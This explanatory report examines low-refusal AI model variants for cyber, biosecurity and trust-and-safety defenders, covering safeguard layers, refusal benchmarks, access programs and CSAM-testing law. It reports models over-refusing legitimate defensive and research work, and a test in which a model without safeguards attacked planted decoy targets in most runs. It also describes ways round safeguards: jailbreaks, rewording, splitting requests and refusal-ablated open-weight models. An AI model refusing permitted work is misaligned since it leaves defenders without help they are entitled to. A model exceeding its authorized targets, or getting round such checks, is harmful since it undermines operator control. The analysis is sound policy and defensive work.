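# AI models with fewer safeguards for defenders: who should get them, and under what controls

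## What is a guardrail-free model variant?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train their AI models to decline requests that look harmful, and run further checks to stop what the training misses. People loosely call a version of a model without these protections a "guardrail-free variant". Almost no available version lacks all of them, so "low-refusal variant" is more accurate. It means any version that refuses less than the public one, regardless of who made it or how users get it. Defenders, whose legitimate protective work requires them to handle harmful content or techniques, have the strongest claim to one.

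*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "how does this persistence mechanism work?" to show that defenders and attackers write the same words and differ only in what they intend to do with the answer. A persistence mechanism is the means by which malicious software survives a restart or a clean-up. A malware analyst who has just taken a sample from an infected server asks the question in order to remove the malware, while a criminal asks it in order to build malware that victims can't remove.

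It does not help much for the analyst to say that they work for the defending team, because a criminal can say the same. Across three models from 2024, Campbell and colleagues found more refusals when prompts declared an authorization than when they did not, possibly because the models had learned to associate such declarations with attempts to trick them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening words. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other. The paper proposes ignoring stated intent and judging the technical substance: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. That would make decisions more consistent, but the analyst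 and the criminal would still get the same answer to the same request. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can get around this approach by splitting a large request into small ones that each look harmless.

This property is usually called dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of its current public model, into four bands. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use covers work like developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and penetration testing, in which professionals break into a client's systems with permission. Low-risk dual-use covers work that helps defenders more than attackers, and benign use is everyday work such as debugging and installing patches. For the high-risk band, Anthropic says that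 only context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorization, separates legitimate uses from harmful ones. The text of a request does not include that context.

A company that cannot see the context of a request has to err on one side, and erring towards caution leads to over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this zone a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The company lists taking malware apart to study it as benign, but its *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, warns ordinary users that safety checks may interrupt malware analysis. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described many cyber defenders as facing high refusal rates across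 the leading models.

Three groups of defenders run into this. Trust-and-safety teams find and remove abusive material on online platforms, so they have to read, sort and describe the worst of it. Biosecurity researchers work out which organisms and genetic sequences could start an outbreak, and how to detect or treat them. Cyber defenders look for flaws in software, study malware and respond to break-ins. The clearest examples of how low-refusal variants work come from cybersecurity, because OpenAI has published its models' answers to the same prompt at different levels of access.

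### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure against misuse, and the large providers combine several. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing a model with unusually strong hacking ability for release, describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers in the surrounding system, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic lists much the same safeguards for Fable 5, plus access controls.

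The first safeguard is refusal training. According to Linder and colleagues, developers write a detailed policy, derive examples from it (some written by people, some synthetic) and train the model on them. This training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so any copy of the parameters includes the refusal behavior. Jailbreaks, prompts built to get around safeguards, can sometimes get past it. OpenAI tests its models with a collection of jailbreaks for forbidden cyber requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model in the summer of 2026, refused 59% of them, and Astra refused 91.5%.

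Classifiers are separate AI systems that scan requests or answers and block or reroute the risky ones. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal signals while it works and can intervene before it finishes. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that this creates friction for harmless users, and it added a button that lets them retry a prompt on a weaker model. Because a classifier is separate from the model, the provider can adjust it, or switch it off for one customer, without changing the model.

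Account enforcement applies to people and organizations rather than single requests. The provider reviews past activity for patterns that no single message would reveal, then restricts or closes accounts. OpenAI also refuses a broader range of cyber help to accounts it rates as higher risk. All this depends on records, so investigators have little to review under zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will keep no record of a customer's requests and answers.

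OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often a model responded to advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login, when safeguards were loosened. Daybreak is the company's program for cyber defenders. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removed the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its upper tier, Daybreak Red, offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had built on the same model and trained to refuse less.

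| Configuration | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, system-level guardrails removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

For requests of this kind, then, nearly all the blocking happens inside the model, and removing the classifiers has almost no effect. This result doesn't necessarily extend to defensive work in general, because OpenAI wrote the test itself and filled it with the most attack-like tasks. It recommends the Blue tier to most defenders for reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to incidents, where the system-level guardrails can get in the way. The 95% figure measures how often the model complied with a request, not how often it succeeded at the task.

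OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of the steps between the extremes. A user asks for a working demonstration of a publicly disclosed flaw, which is a normal way to check that a patch works. The default model flags the chat as a possible risk or offers a safer substitute, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. The same model writes the demonstration for a vetted account with relaxed classifiers. It declines a follow-up request to try the demonstration on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the more permissive version, goes ahead. None of the three configurations can determine from the prompt whether the user has the website owner's permission.

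Companies usually tighten account enforcement as they loosen the other layers. OpenAI requires identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal attestations for Daybreak. Anthropic requires members of its equivalent program to let it retain their data to watch for misuse, although it exempts some organizations that already had a zero-retention arrangement. In effect, the companies judge the user instead of the request, and they then have to keep checking that judgment.

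Safeguards also limit what the model does on its own initiative, so a trusted user who gets a model with fewer safeguards gives up some of that protection. In one test, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs. Astra never did, so the danger varies considerably between models.

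### Four things that go by the name "uncensored"

The mildest variant is a public model with relaxed classifiers for approved accounts, such as Daybreak Blue. Here the "variant" may be only a setting. According to OpenAI, approved users get reduced refusals only when that setting is switched on for a given request. Anthropic has done something similar with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of one model, the first for general use with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the second with the relevant safeguards lifted and, at launch, only for a small number of trusted partners.

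A variant trained to be more permissive goes further, because the developer has changed the model itself. Such a variant is not necessarily more capable. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive on security tasks and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. Its successor also gained some skills, but wrote worse vulnerability reports than the general model it came from. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest model in the line in November 2026. That model's training is meant to keep it within the scope that researchers set, so a developer can remove some restraints while adding others.

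A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse them, and its developer normally keeps it in-house. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such models as versions with safeguards and other harmlessness training removed. Developers use them to measure what a model can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed a dangerous task. When Anthropic tested the later Claude Opus 5 on running a covert influence campaign, the finished model refused, so only tests of the helpful-only version could show that the underlying ability fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need. A defender who asks a company for "the model without guardrails" may well mean a helpful-only model, but the programs for cyber defenders offer either a public model with lighter checks or one trained specifically for that work.

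The last kind is made by someone other than the developer, starting from an open-weight model, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. A refusal-ablated model is an open-weight model that has been altered so that it rarely or never refuses. The alteration removes, or "ablates", the tendency to refuse but adds no knowledge. Campbell and colleagues see an imbalance between attackers, who can choose such a model or remove the refusals themselves, and defenders in organizations with rules to follow, who will tend to stay with safety-trained models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) gave the expected arrival of many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, as a reason to equip defenders early.

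This last kind differs from the others in where the model runs. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can log the customer's requests and cut off access. With downloaded weights, the user has the whole model. Refusal training is the only safeguard built into the weights, and the alteration removes it. An organization that runs such a model can still add its own logs and filters, and may prefer to do so because sensitive material then never leaves its machines, but no outsider can make it add them or check that it has.

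| Variant | Who controls it | Can use be logged? | Can access be revoked? | What is still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model with relaxed classifiers | The provider | Yes, by the provider, unless it has agreed to keep no records | Yes | Whatever the model's own training refuses, and any classifiers left on |
| Variant trained to be more permissive | The provider | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Less, but some trained refusals and system checks remain |
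| Helpful-only model | The laboratory that made it | Yes, internally | Yes, while the weights stay inside | Little or nothing in the model itself; the laboratory relies on restricting who can use it |
| Refusal-ablated open-weight model | Whoever holds a copy | Only by the person or organization running it | No | Little or nothing, unless the operator adds filters |

The programs for defenders draw on the first two rows, so "guardrail-free" describes them badly. OpenAI says Daybreak does not "remove all safeguards or all refusals" and warns that some can still apply even in the upper tier. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it now supplies to approved security professionals, refused malicious requests at rates comparable to those of its other recent models while helping with dual-use ones. Under an earlier version of its terms, Anthropic would consider unblocking high-risk dual-use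 work for applicants to its program, but the ordinary application could not unlock prohibited uses such as ransomware development or mass data theft. Anthropic says defenders regularly use some of the techniques on its prohibited list, including evading security software. An approved team doing legitimate work can therefore still be refused.

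## How much do ordinary safeguards hinder cyber and biosecurity defenders?

How much ordinary safeguards hinder defenders depends more on the task than on the profession. In tests from 2026, leading models almost never refused to investigate a break-in from its logs, but some refused nearly every exercise that involved attacking a system. In biology, several models refused a large share of ordinary research requests, including ones adapted from published papers.

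### Refusals in biology

The most detailed measurement in biology is *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), from LatchBio and American Wetware, two companies that work on AI for the life sciences. Fourteen subject-matter experts wrote its 107 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use files and tools to work through a job in many steps. The experts adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research and invented 46 "Red-Team" tasks, each with a hazard hidden, usually in an attached file, so that the wording alone looks innocent. In one Routine task, the user requests peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. In one Red-Team task, the user requests help producing an unnamed protein, and the agent can discover that it is a toxin only by examining the attached sequence. The team labeled every task by biosafety level, type of organism,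 type of request and technical field.

A task labeled Routine can still be harmful. Wintermute and colleagues do not expect an ideal model to accept all 61, but a model that refuses one is stricter than the journals that publish such work.

They presented the tasks in two ways. In the direct framing, the agent received the task as an ordinary request. In the "meta" framing, it had to say whether the task should go ahead ("accept" or "refuse") and name the kind of risk. A "refuse" on a Red-Team task counted as correct only if the stated risk matched one that a human reviewer had assigned. They tested 16 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, and ran each three times on every task. They also recorded whether each refusal came from the provider's filter (an "API refusal") or from the model itself (a "model refusal").

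Under the direct framing, the pairings refused between 7% and 74% of Routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of Red-Team tasks. Nearly all of them refused legitimate work more often than concealed hazards, and the gap widened as the biosafety level rose from 1 to 3, to the disadvantage of people who study dangerous pathogens. Refusal rates for the two kinds of task were strongly correlated across pairings (0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the wording of a request, rather than the biology in it, sets off most refusals. However, the test's design exaggerates the gap, because the experts kept obvious warning words out of the Red-Team tasks, while many Routine tasks contain terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The result shows that careful wording gets hazards past the filters, but not that the filters stop more scientists than attackers in everyday use.

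Most of the refusals were API refusals, in which a filter blocks the task before the model sees it. The filter on GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of Routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%, or about 7% of those that reached it. For advanced hacking requests, by contrast, OpenAI reports that removing the filters barely changed how often the model complied. A provider could therefore help many biologists by relaxing a filter on their accounts, but someone who needs working exploits needs a differently trained model.

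Having the model rather than the filter judge requests had mixed results. In the meta framing, GPT-5.5 refused 20% of Routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked, so asking it to look for danger made it more likely to refuse legitimate work. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of Red-Team tasks in this framing, compared with 13% in the direct framing. Wintermute and colleagues call these estimates preliminary because the filters left few runs for the models to judge.

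*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how the target protein alone affects refusals, using 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The task stays the same within each set, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a serious pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless versions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or fewer. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.6, which refused 33.3%. Both versions refused every prompt in the highest-risk group, so Opus 4.7's extra strictness did not block any more of those prompts.

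*BioFirewall* (2026) tests models on a task closer to biosecurity work than protein design is: screening biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 94 of 200 sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89. Of Sonnet 5's refusals, 37 concerned harmless sequences, so a laboratory that treated refusals as warning signs would get false alarms. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 screened all 200.

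Safeguards sometimes catch a harmful task even when its wording hides its purpose. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused one such task in *ABC-Bench* (2026) every time. Both Claude models also refused more than half of the runs on a task about designing DNA fragments, but refusals were rare on a task about programming a laboratory robot.

### Refusals in cybersecurity

The study by Campbell and colleagues discussed earlier used 2,390 real prompts, which student teams had typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition while protecting live systems against professional attackers. The three models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with rates of 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a machine's settings against attack), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. The press has tended to cite the highest rate. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Safety Regulations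 in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026), for example, gives "nearly 44 percent". The refusal rates are probably too high even for the 2024 models that produced them, because Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. When three of them checked 200 responses by hand, they counted refusals in 35%, whereas the search had counted 50%.

Newer models show a sharper divide between kinds of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the same models on offensive and defensive tasks. The offensive test, Cybench, has 39 hacking challenges in a sealed environment. The defensive test has 31 questions about a web defacement and a ransomware attack, which the model answers by searching security logs. Each model attempted each challenge and question three times.

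| Model | Hacking runs refused | Hacking challenges solved | Log investigation runs with a refusal | Log investigation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 0% | 5 of 93 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 0 of 93 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 117 | 76.2% | 2 of 93 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 117 | 94.1% | 0 of 93 | 81.0% |

The safeguards on Fable 5 and Sol therefore hindered an analyst who reads logs very little, but made both models nearly unusable for a penetration tester. The providers intend much of this restriction, but defenders also need to attempt attacks. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report on researchers' complaints, cites Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group. He says it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce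 it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration.

Verified security users still get refusals. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five agents could find and exploit flaws in 13 Android applications. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42.4%, although both had the access Anthropic gives to verified security users. The team saw no refusals from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Sol had refused nine in ten of the Cybench runs, so a model's refusal rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another, even when both involve attacks.

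### Accounts of blocked work

Practitioners' accounts add detail about the effects of a refusal, but they cannot establish how common refusals are. In April 2026, Graham Helton, who writes about offensive security, asked Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) reproduces the resulting error message, which described the request as an apparent breach of Anthropic's usage policy, pointed to the company's verification program, and suggested using an older model in the meantime. Anthropic approved Helton's application to the program within days.

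A delay of days matters more to someone who has already found a vulnerability. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post by the developer who blogs as techtipsy, reports asking Claude Code in November 2026 to look for easy security improvements in techtipsy's own product. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, according to the post, and then safeguards stopped the work. The post objects to the verification program's waiting time, its demand for an identity document and the loss of any exemption from data retention. It also describes earlier refusals when techtipsy wanted to know whether published attack code would work against their own services. The older model that Claude Code offered as an alternative also resisted.

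Some complaints go further than the measurements support. The day after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quoted the researcher Valentina Palmiotti as saying that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Kassianik and colleagues' results, published in July, support her claim for hacking challenges but not for log investigations. Two other critics helped write the studies themselves. Alex Levinson, who told IEEE Spectrum that guardrails had been getting in the way since 2023, co-wrote the paper on the student competition. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, whose "daily experience is one of frustration" according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, is a senior author of that benchmark.

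In the best-known case, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Its security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Log analysis was the only task that no model refused in the student competition, so the requests were probably blocked because of the attacker's material in the logs, not the task itself.

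The story spread quickly and became political. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quoted David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, who said the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that American models should face no limits on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face had written that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". SANS, a security training organization, and Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* used the incident to warn other security teams about refusals. All this coverage concerns one episode, and Hugging Face's disclosure does not name the providers, give the number of blocked requests or mention whether the company had applied for vetted access.

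### Would something simpler than a special variant work?

Rewording a request reduces refusals somewhat. When Campbell and colleagues removed the declaration of authorization from prompts that had one and kept the technical request, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Weidener and colleagues varied the general instructions that a model receives before the question. This changed the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models they tested by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of three models from other companies by 27 to 87 points. Rewording also requires a person to notice the refusal and try again, and Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated agent responding to a break-in may simply fail. A phrasing that works for defenders also works for attackers, so providers have reason to block it.

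Switching to another model works better, but choosing one only because it refuses less can set a defender back more than the refusals would have. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the hacking challenges that Fable 5 refused, and the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4%. But DeepSeek scored only 73.0% on the log investigations, about 21 points below Claude Opus 4.8. In the Android test, GLM-5.2 never refused and its exploits traced back to six distinct vulnerabilities, while Opus 5 found ten despite refusing in two out of five runs.

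In biology, some of the permissive models have very weak safeguards. Weidener and colleagues also tested 15 openly harmful prompts, and Mistral Large 3 refused only one of 75 attempts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is more encouraging. It refused 96% of attempts at the harmful prompts but only 17% of the research prompts in the highest-risk group. The study measured whether models would answer rather than the quality of their science, so it remains unclear whether Gemini would be an adequate replacement in a laboratory.

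Better filters could remove much of the problem. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless protein-design prompts and 81.7% of the highest-risk ones, separating the two much better than Opus 4.7 did. A filter that examined attached files could also distinguish a request for a toxin from a request for something that binds to it. Such filters would spare many ordinary researchers from having to apply for a model with fewer safeguards. They would help little when defenders and attackers make the same request, so the provider would still have to decide how much risk to accept from a given group of users. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a consumer assistant open to everyone and a controlled platform for verified scientists should have different refusal thresholds.

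### A test of need

The evidence supports giving a defender a low-refusal variant for a particular task if the task is legitimate, ordinary safeguards block it, and no adequate substitute exists. An applicant could show that the task is legitimate with, for example, proof of owning the system or a client's written permission.

A single refusal is weak evidence that a task is blocked. Wintermute and colleagues found that refusals varied between identical runs, and InternetUA reports that even verified researchers can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. A record of repeated attempts would be stronger evidence.

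A substitute is adequate if it does the job well enough, is ready in time and keeps sensitive data where it has to stay. Hugging Face met the first two conditions of the test but not the last, the lack of an adequate substitute, because GLM-5.2 did the work and kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. A smaller company without the hardware to run such a model might have met all three. techtipsy could have made a one-line fix by hand, but had a stronger case for help with the published attack code, because the older model also resisted helping with it. A laboratory that cannot screen sequences with Sonnet 5 should first check whether Haiku 4.5 is accurate enough.

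Safeguards can hinder members of the same security team to different degrees, depending on their work. Someone who reads logs seldom needs special access, but a colleague who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable may well need it. Findings about how much safeguards hinder defenders also go out of date when models change. Biologists found that Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless protein-design prompts as Opus 4.6, the model it replaced.

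## What do trust-and-safety teams need, and what does the law allow?

Trust-and-safety teams use AI models to identify posts that break the rules and to generate harmful examples for training or testing a classifier. They also probe models to see what the models will produce. Of these three uses, only generating examples regularly calls for a low-refusal variant. Child sexual abuse material is an exception, because making the example may itself be a crime.

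### Reading harmful content

A moderator may ask a model to label a post by whether it breaks the platform's rule on hate speech and, if so, which part of the rule. The model has to read harmful text but not write any. Harmful input alone can still trigger a refusal, as it probably did when Hugging Face's security team submitted an attacker's commands to commercial models.

*Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) describes six months of informal tests of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on text and images containing ethnic slurs. A quotation from a speech by the civil rights leader Malcolm X triggered a content warning, and the system would not name the speaker. It explained the quotation only after Boicel uploaded a screenshot of it. Slurs against Asian people triggered fewer warnings. When Boicel used a slur for Pakistanis to request a picture, the linked image generator drew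 a Pakistani person. When told to act as a content moderator at Meta, the system acknowledged that the word was offensive but still produced the picture.

Both faults would hurt a moderation team, because refusals leave posts unlabeled and uneven treatment of slurs makes the model miss more abuse of some groups than of others. Boicel calls the experiments "not scientific", and OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4, so the experiments illustrate the faults but don't show how common they are now. The refusal rates from biology and cybersecurity also varied too much from task to task to predict the rates in moderation. A platform can measure both faults by running a model on a sample of posts its staff have already labeled, counting the refusals, and comparing the model's labels with the staff's for each targeted group. It should also check which posts the model refuses, because if they are mostly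 the worst ones, any estimate of abuse based on the remaining labels will be too low.

Much of this work does not need a general-purpose model. An ordinary moderation classifier learns fixed categories from many labeled examples, so changing a category means labeling and training again. A policy-following classifier receives the platform's written rule together with the post. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models of this kind, which reason from the rule to a label and show their reasoning. A platform can therefore change a rule and apply it within hours instead of weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. A moderator can also read the reasoning when a user appeals. OpenAI trained these models to judge content against a policy that the platform supplies, so harmful input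 is a normal part of their task. TechInformed reports that the smaller model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so even a modest platform can run it without sending users' posts to another company.

In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the models for nuanced subjects, for risks where a platform has too few examples to train a good classifier, and for work where a clear explanation matters more than speed. The models still make many mistakes. On an internal OpenAI test that applies several policies at once, which is harder than applying one, the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative. TechInformed notes that large classifiers trained on labeled data can do better on some complex risks, and that cost and delay may prevent a platform from checking every post with the safeguard models. A platform could use a small, fast classifier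 for most posts and send only the doubtful ones to a safeguard model.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models read only text, so moderators need other tools for images and video. For most written material, though, these models are an adequate substitute for a low-refusal variant, so moderators do not need one to read posts.

### Generating harmful examples

Trust-and-safety teams sometimes need a model to write harmful text so they can train a classifier to detect it. Suppose a platform finds thirty messages from an extremist group recruiting teenage gamers in slang that is missing from its classifier's training data. Thirty messages are too few to train on, so the team wants a model to write several hundred variations, along with harmless messages in the same slang so that the classifier learns the difference. A safety-trained model may refuse, or it may comply but tone the messages down. Toned-down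 messages could do more damage than a refusal, because the team may not notice the problem until the classifier misses real recruiters.

The platform can first try training on posts it has already removed, where privacy law allows, and having employees write some examples by hand. A policy-following classifier may need no training set, but the team still has to check that it recognizes the new slang. A fair check requires examples that nobody used in writing the policy. A low-refusal variant is most useful where real examples are scarce and the material is lawful to write. The team then has to protect the output, because recruiters could also use several hundred convincing recruitment messages.

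It is unclear whether any large laboratory offers trust-and-safety teams a vetted tier comparable to those for cyber defenders and biologists. Large platforms may have private terms with their suppliers. OpenAI's public offer to moderators includes gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download under a permissive license without proving who they are. OpenAI developed it with ROOST, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded to build shared safety tools. The model helps teams label posts but not write them, so a team that needs synthetic data may have to negotiate with a provider or run an open model that rarely refuses requests.

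### Probing a model

A platform about to offer a chatbot to teenagers needs to know how that chatbot behaves with its safeguards in place, so a low-refusal variant would be the wrong thing to test. A refusal is a useful result in this kind of test.

Outside testers mainly need permission, because a provider may mistake someone who sends hundreds of harmful prompts for an abuser and close the account. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protections for outside research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies commit to protecting good-faith researchers from account suspensions and legal action. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

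Developers that want to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed already have their own helpful-only versions.

### Child sexual abuse material in the United States

Getting a chatbot to write a racist speech exposes a fault in the model, but a tester who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may have committed a crime.

Developers cannot rule out that a model will generate CSAM just by removing such material from its training data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, trained image models on separate pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blond people wearing glasses, a combination absent from the training data. A model might combine lawful pictures of children with lawful adult content in the same way. Because intentionally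 generating CSAM is illegal in the US, developers either test with harmless stand-ins like these or don't test at all. Tests with stand-ins can show that a model combines concepts, but not whether its safeguards would block a request for CSAM.

Kale and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, also set out who may do what:

- Platforms and AI developers can use hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images, to find copies, and they have legal duties to report CSAM. In limited cases they may train detectors on data derived from material found on their own services.
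- Reporting hotlines, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, can receive and store the material. They can also give other organizations controlled access to it for building detectors, but they cannot generate it.
- Law enforcement agencies can generate it to assess a model, but may lack the budget or the technical expertise.

The only group with clear authority to run the test may therefore be unable to do so.

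These restrictions mainly concern images. Federal law defines child pornography as a "visual depiction" (Lee, 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). Invented grooming messages for training a text classifier fall outside that definition, although US obscenity law can apply to text. In this area of child protection, a low-refusal language model might be both useful and lawful, but a team would want legal advice first.

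The ruling in the *Anderegg* case might seem to help testers. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg of using the image model Stable Diffusion to make sexually explicit images of children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending such material to a minor. The trial court dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects possession of such images at home if they depict no real person and never leave the house.

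That protection gives a company very little, because its offices and servers are not a private home and its staff would need to share the results. A tester also cannot be sure that a generated face does not resemble a real child. The appeal did not concern the production charge, and a tester who prompts a model for an image is producing one. Even the narrow protection may not last, because Judge Lee invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it.

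US law has no safe harbor to protect people who do this kind of testing in good faith from prosecution. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create one so that companies can test their models rigorously. In an opinion article summarized by Newser, Pfefferkorn compares AI testers with security researchers, whom the Justice Department did not protect until 2022, after major Russian hacks.

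The comparison with security research is a good argument that the law can distinguish testers from criminals. But a security researcher can usually document a flaw without keeping anything illegal, whereas the evidence from a successful CSAM test is itself illegal to hold. If anyone could claim legal protection for testing, an offender caught with such images could say they came from a test. Kale and colleagues recommend a narrower arrangement in which vetted institutions carry out secure evaluations, which would make that excuse much harder to use.

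A safe harbor also would not make a reluctant company test its models. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about changing the law, but doubts that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer. Congress has so far shown more interest in protecting people who store abuse material than in protecting testers. The Senate passed a bill, *To limit liability for certain entities storing child sexual abuse material*, to protect those who store it for law enforcement, but the bill would not help someone who needs to generate a test image.

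A company cannot make illegal work legal by approving a customer for an access tier. It can relax its classifiers, leave the account open and promise not to sue, but prosecutors can still bring charges. The provider might even have to report its own customer, because its duty to report CSAM still applies to approved accounts. A moderation tier should therefore keep CSAM blocked for everyone except testers authorized by law.

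### The UK's defense for authorized testers

The UK plans to authorize testers in advance. It is illegal there to create, possess or distribute CSAM, including images made with AI. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies that want to test for it are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". The Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that runs the UK's reporting hotline, also wrote in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that a tester could commit an offense by inadvertently creating an illegal image.

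Parliament responded with sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on June 29, 2026. These sections let the Secretary of State create a defense through regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft. No such regulations appear to exist as of early December 2026, so testers still face the same legal risk as before.

Testers will need an authorization from the Secretary of State under the planned system. The regulations may allow ministers to attach conditions, to suspend or withdraw the authorization, and to charge fees. They may also make breaking a condition a crime punishable with a fine. In its memorandum to the UK Parliament, the government leaves the conditions to administrative arrangements and says it expects them to be technical. It is therefore too early to say how testers will have to store and delete illegal output, or protect the staff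 who see it. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, and the Act does not exclude platforms.

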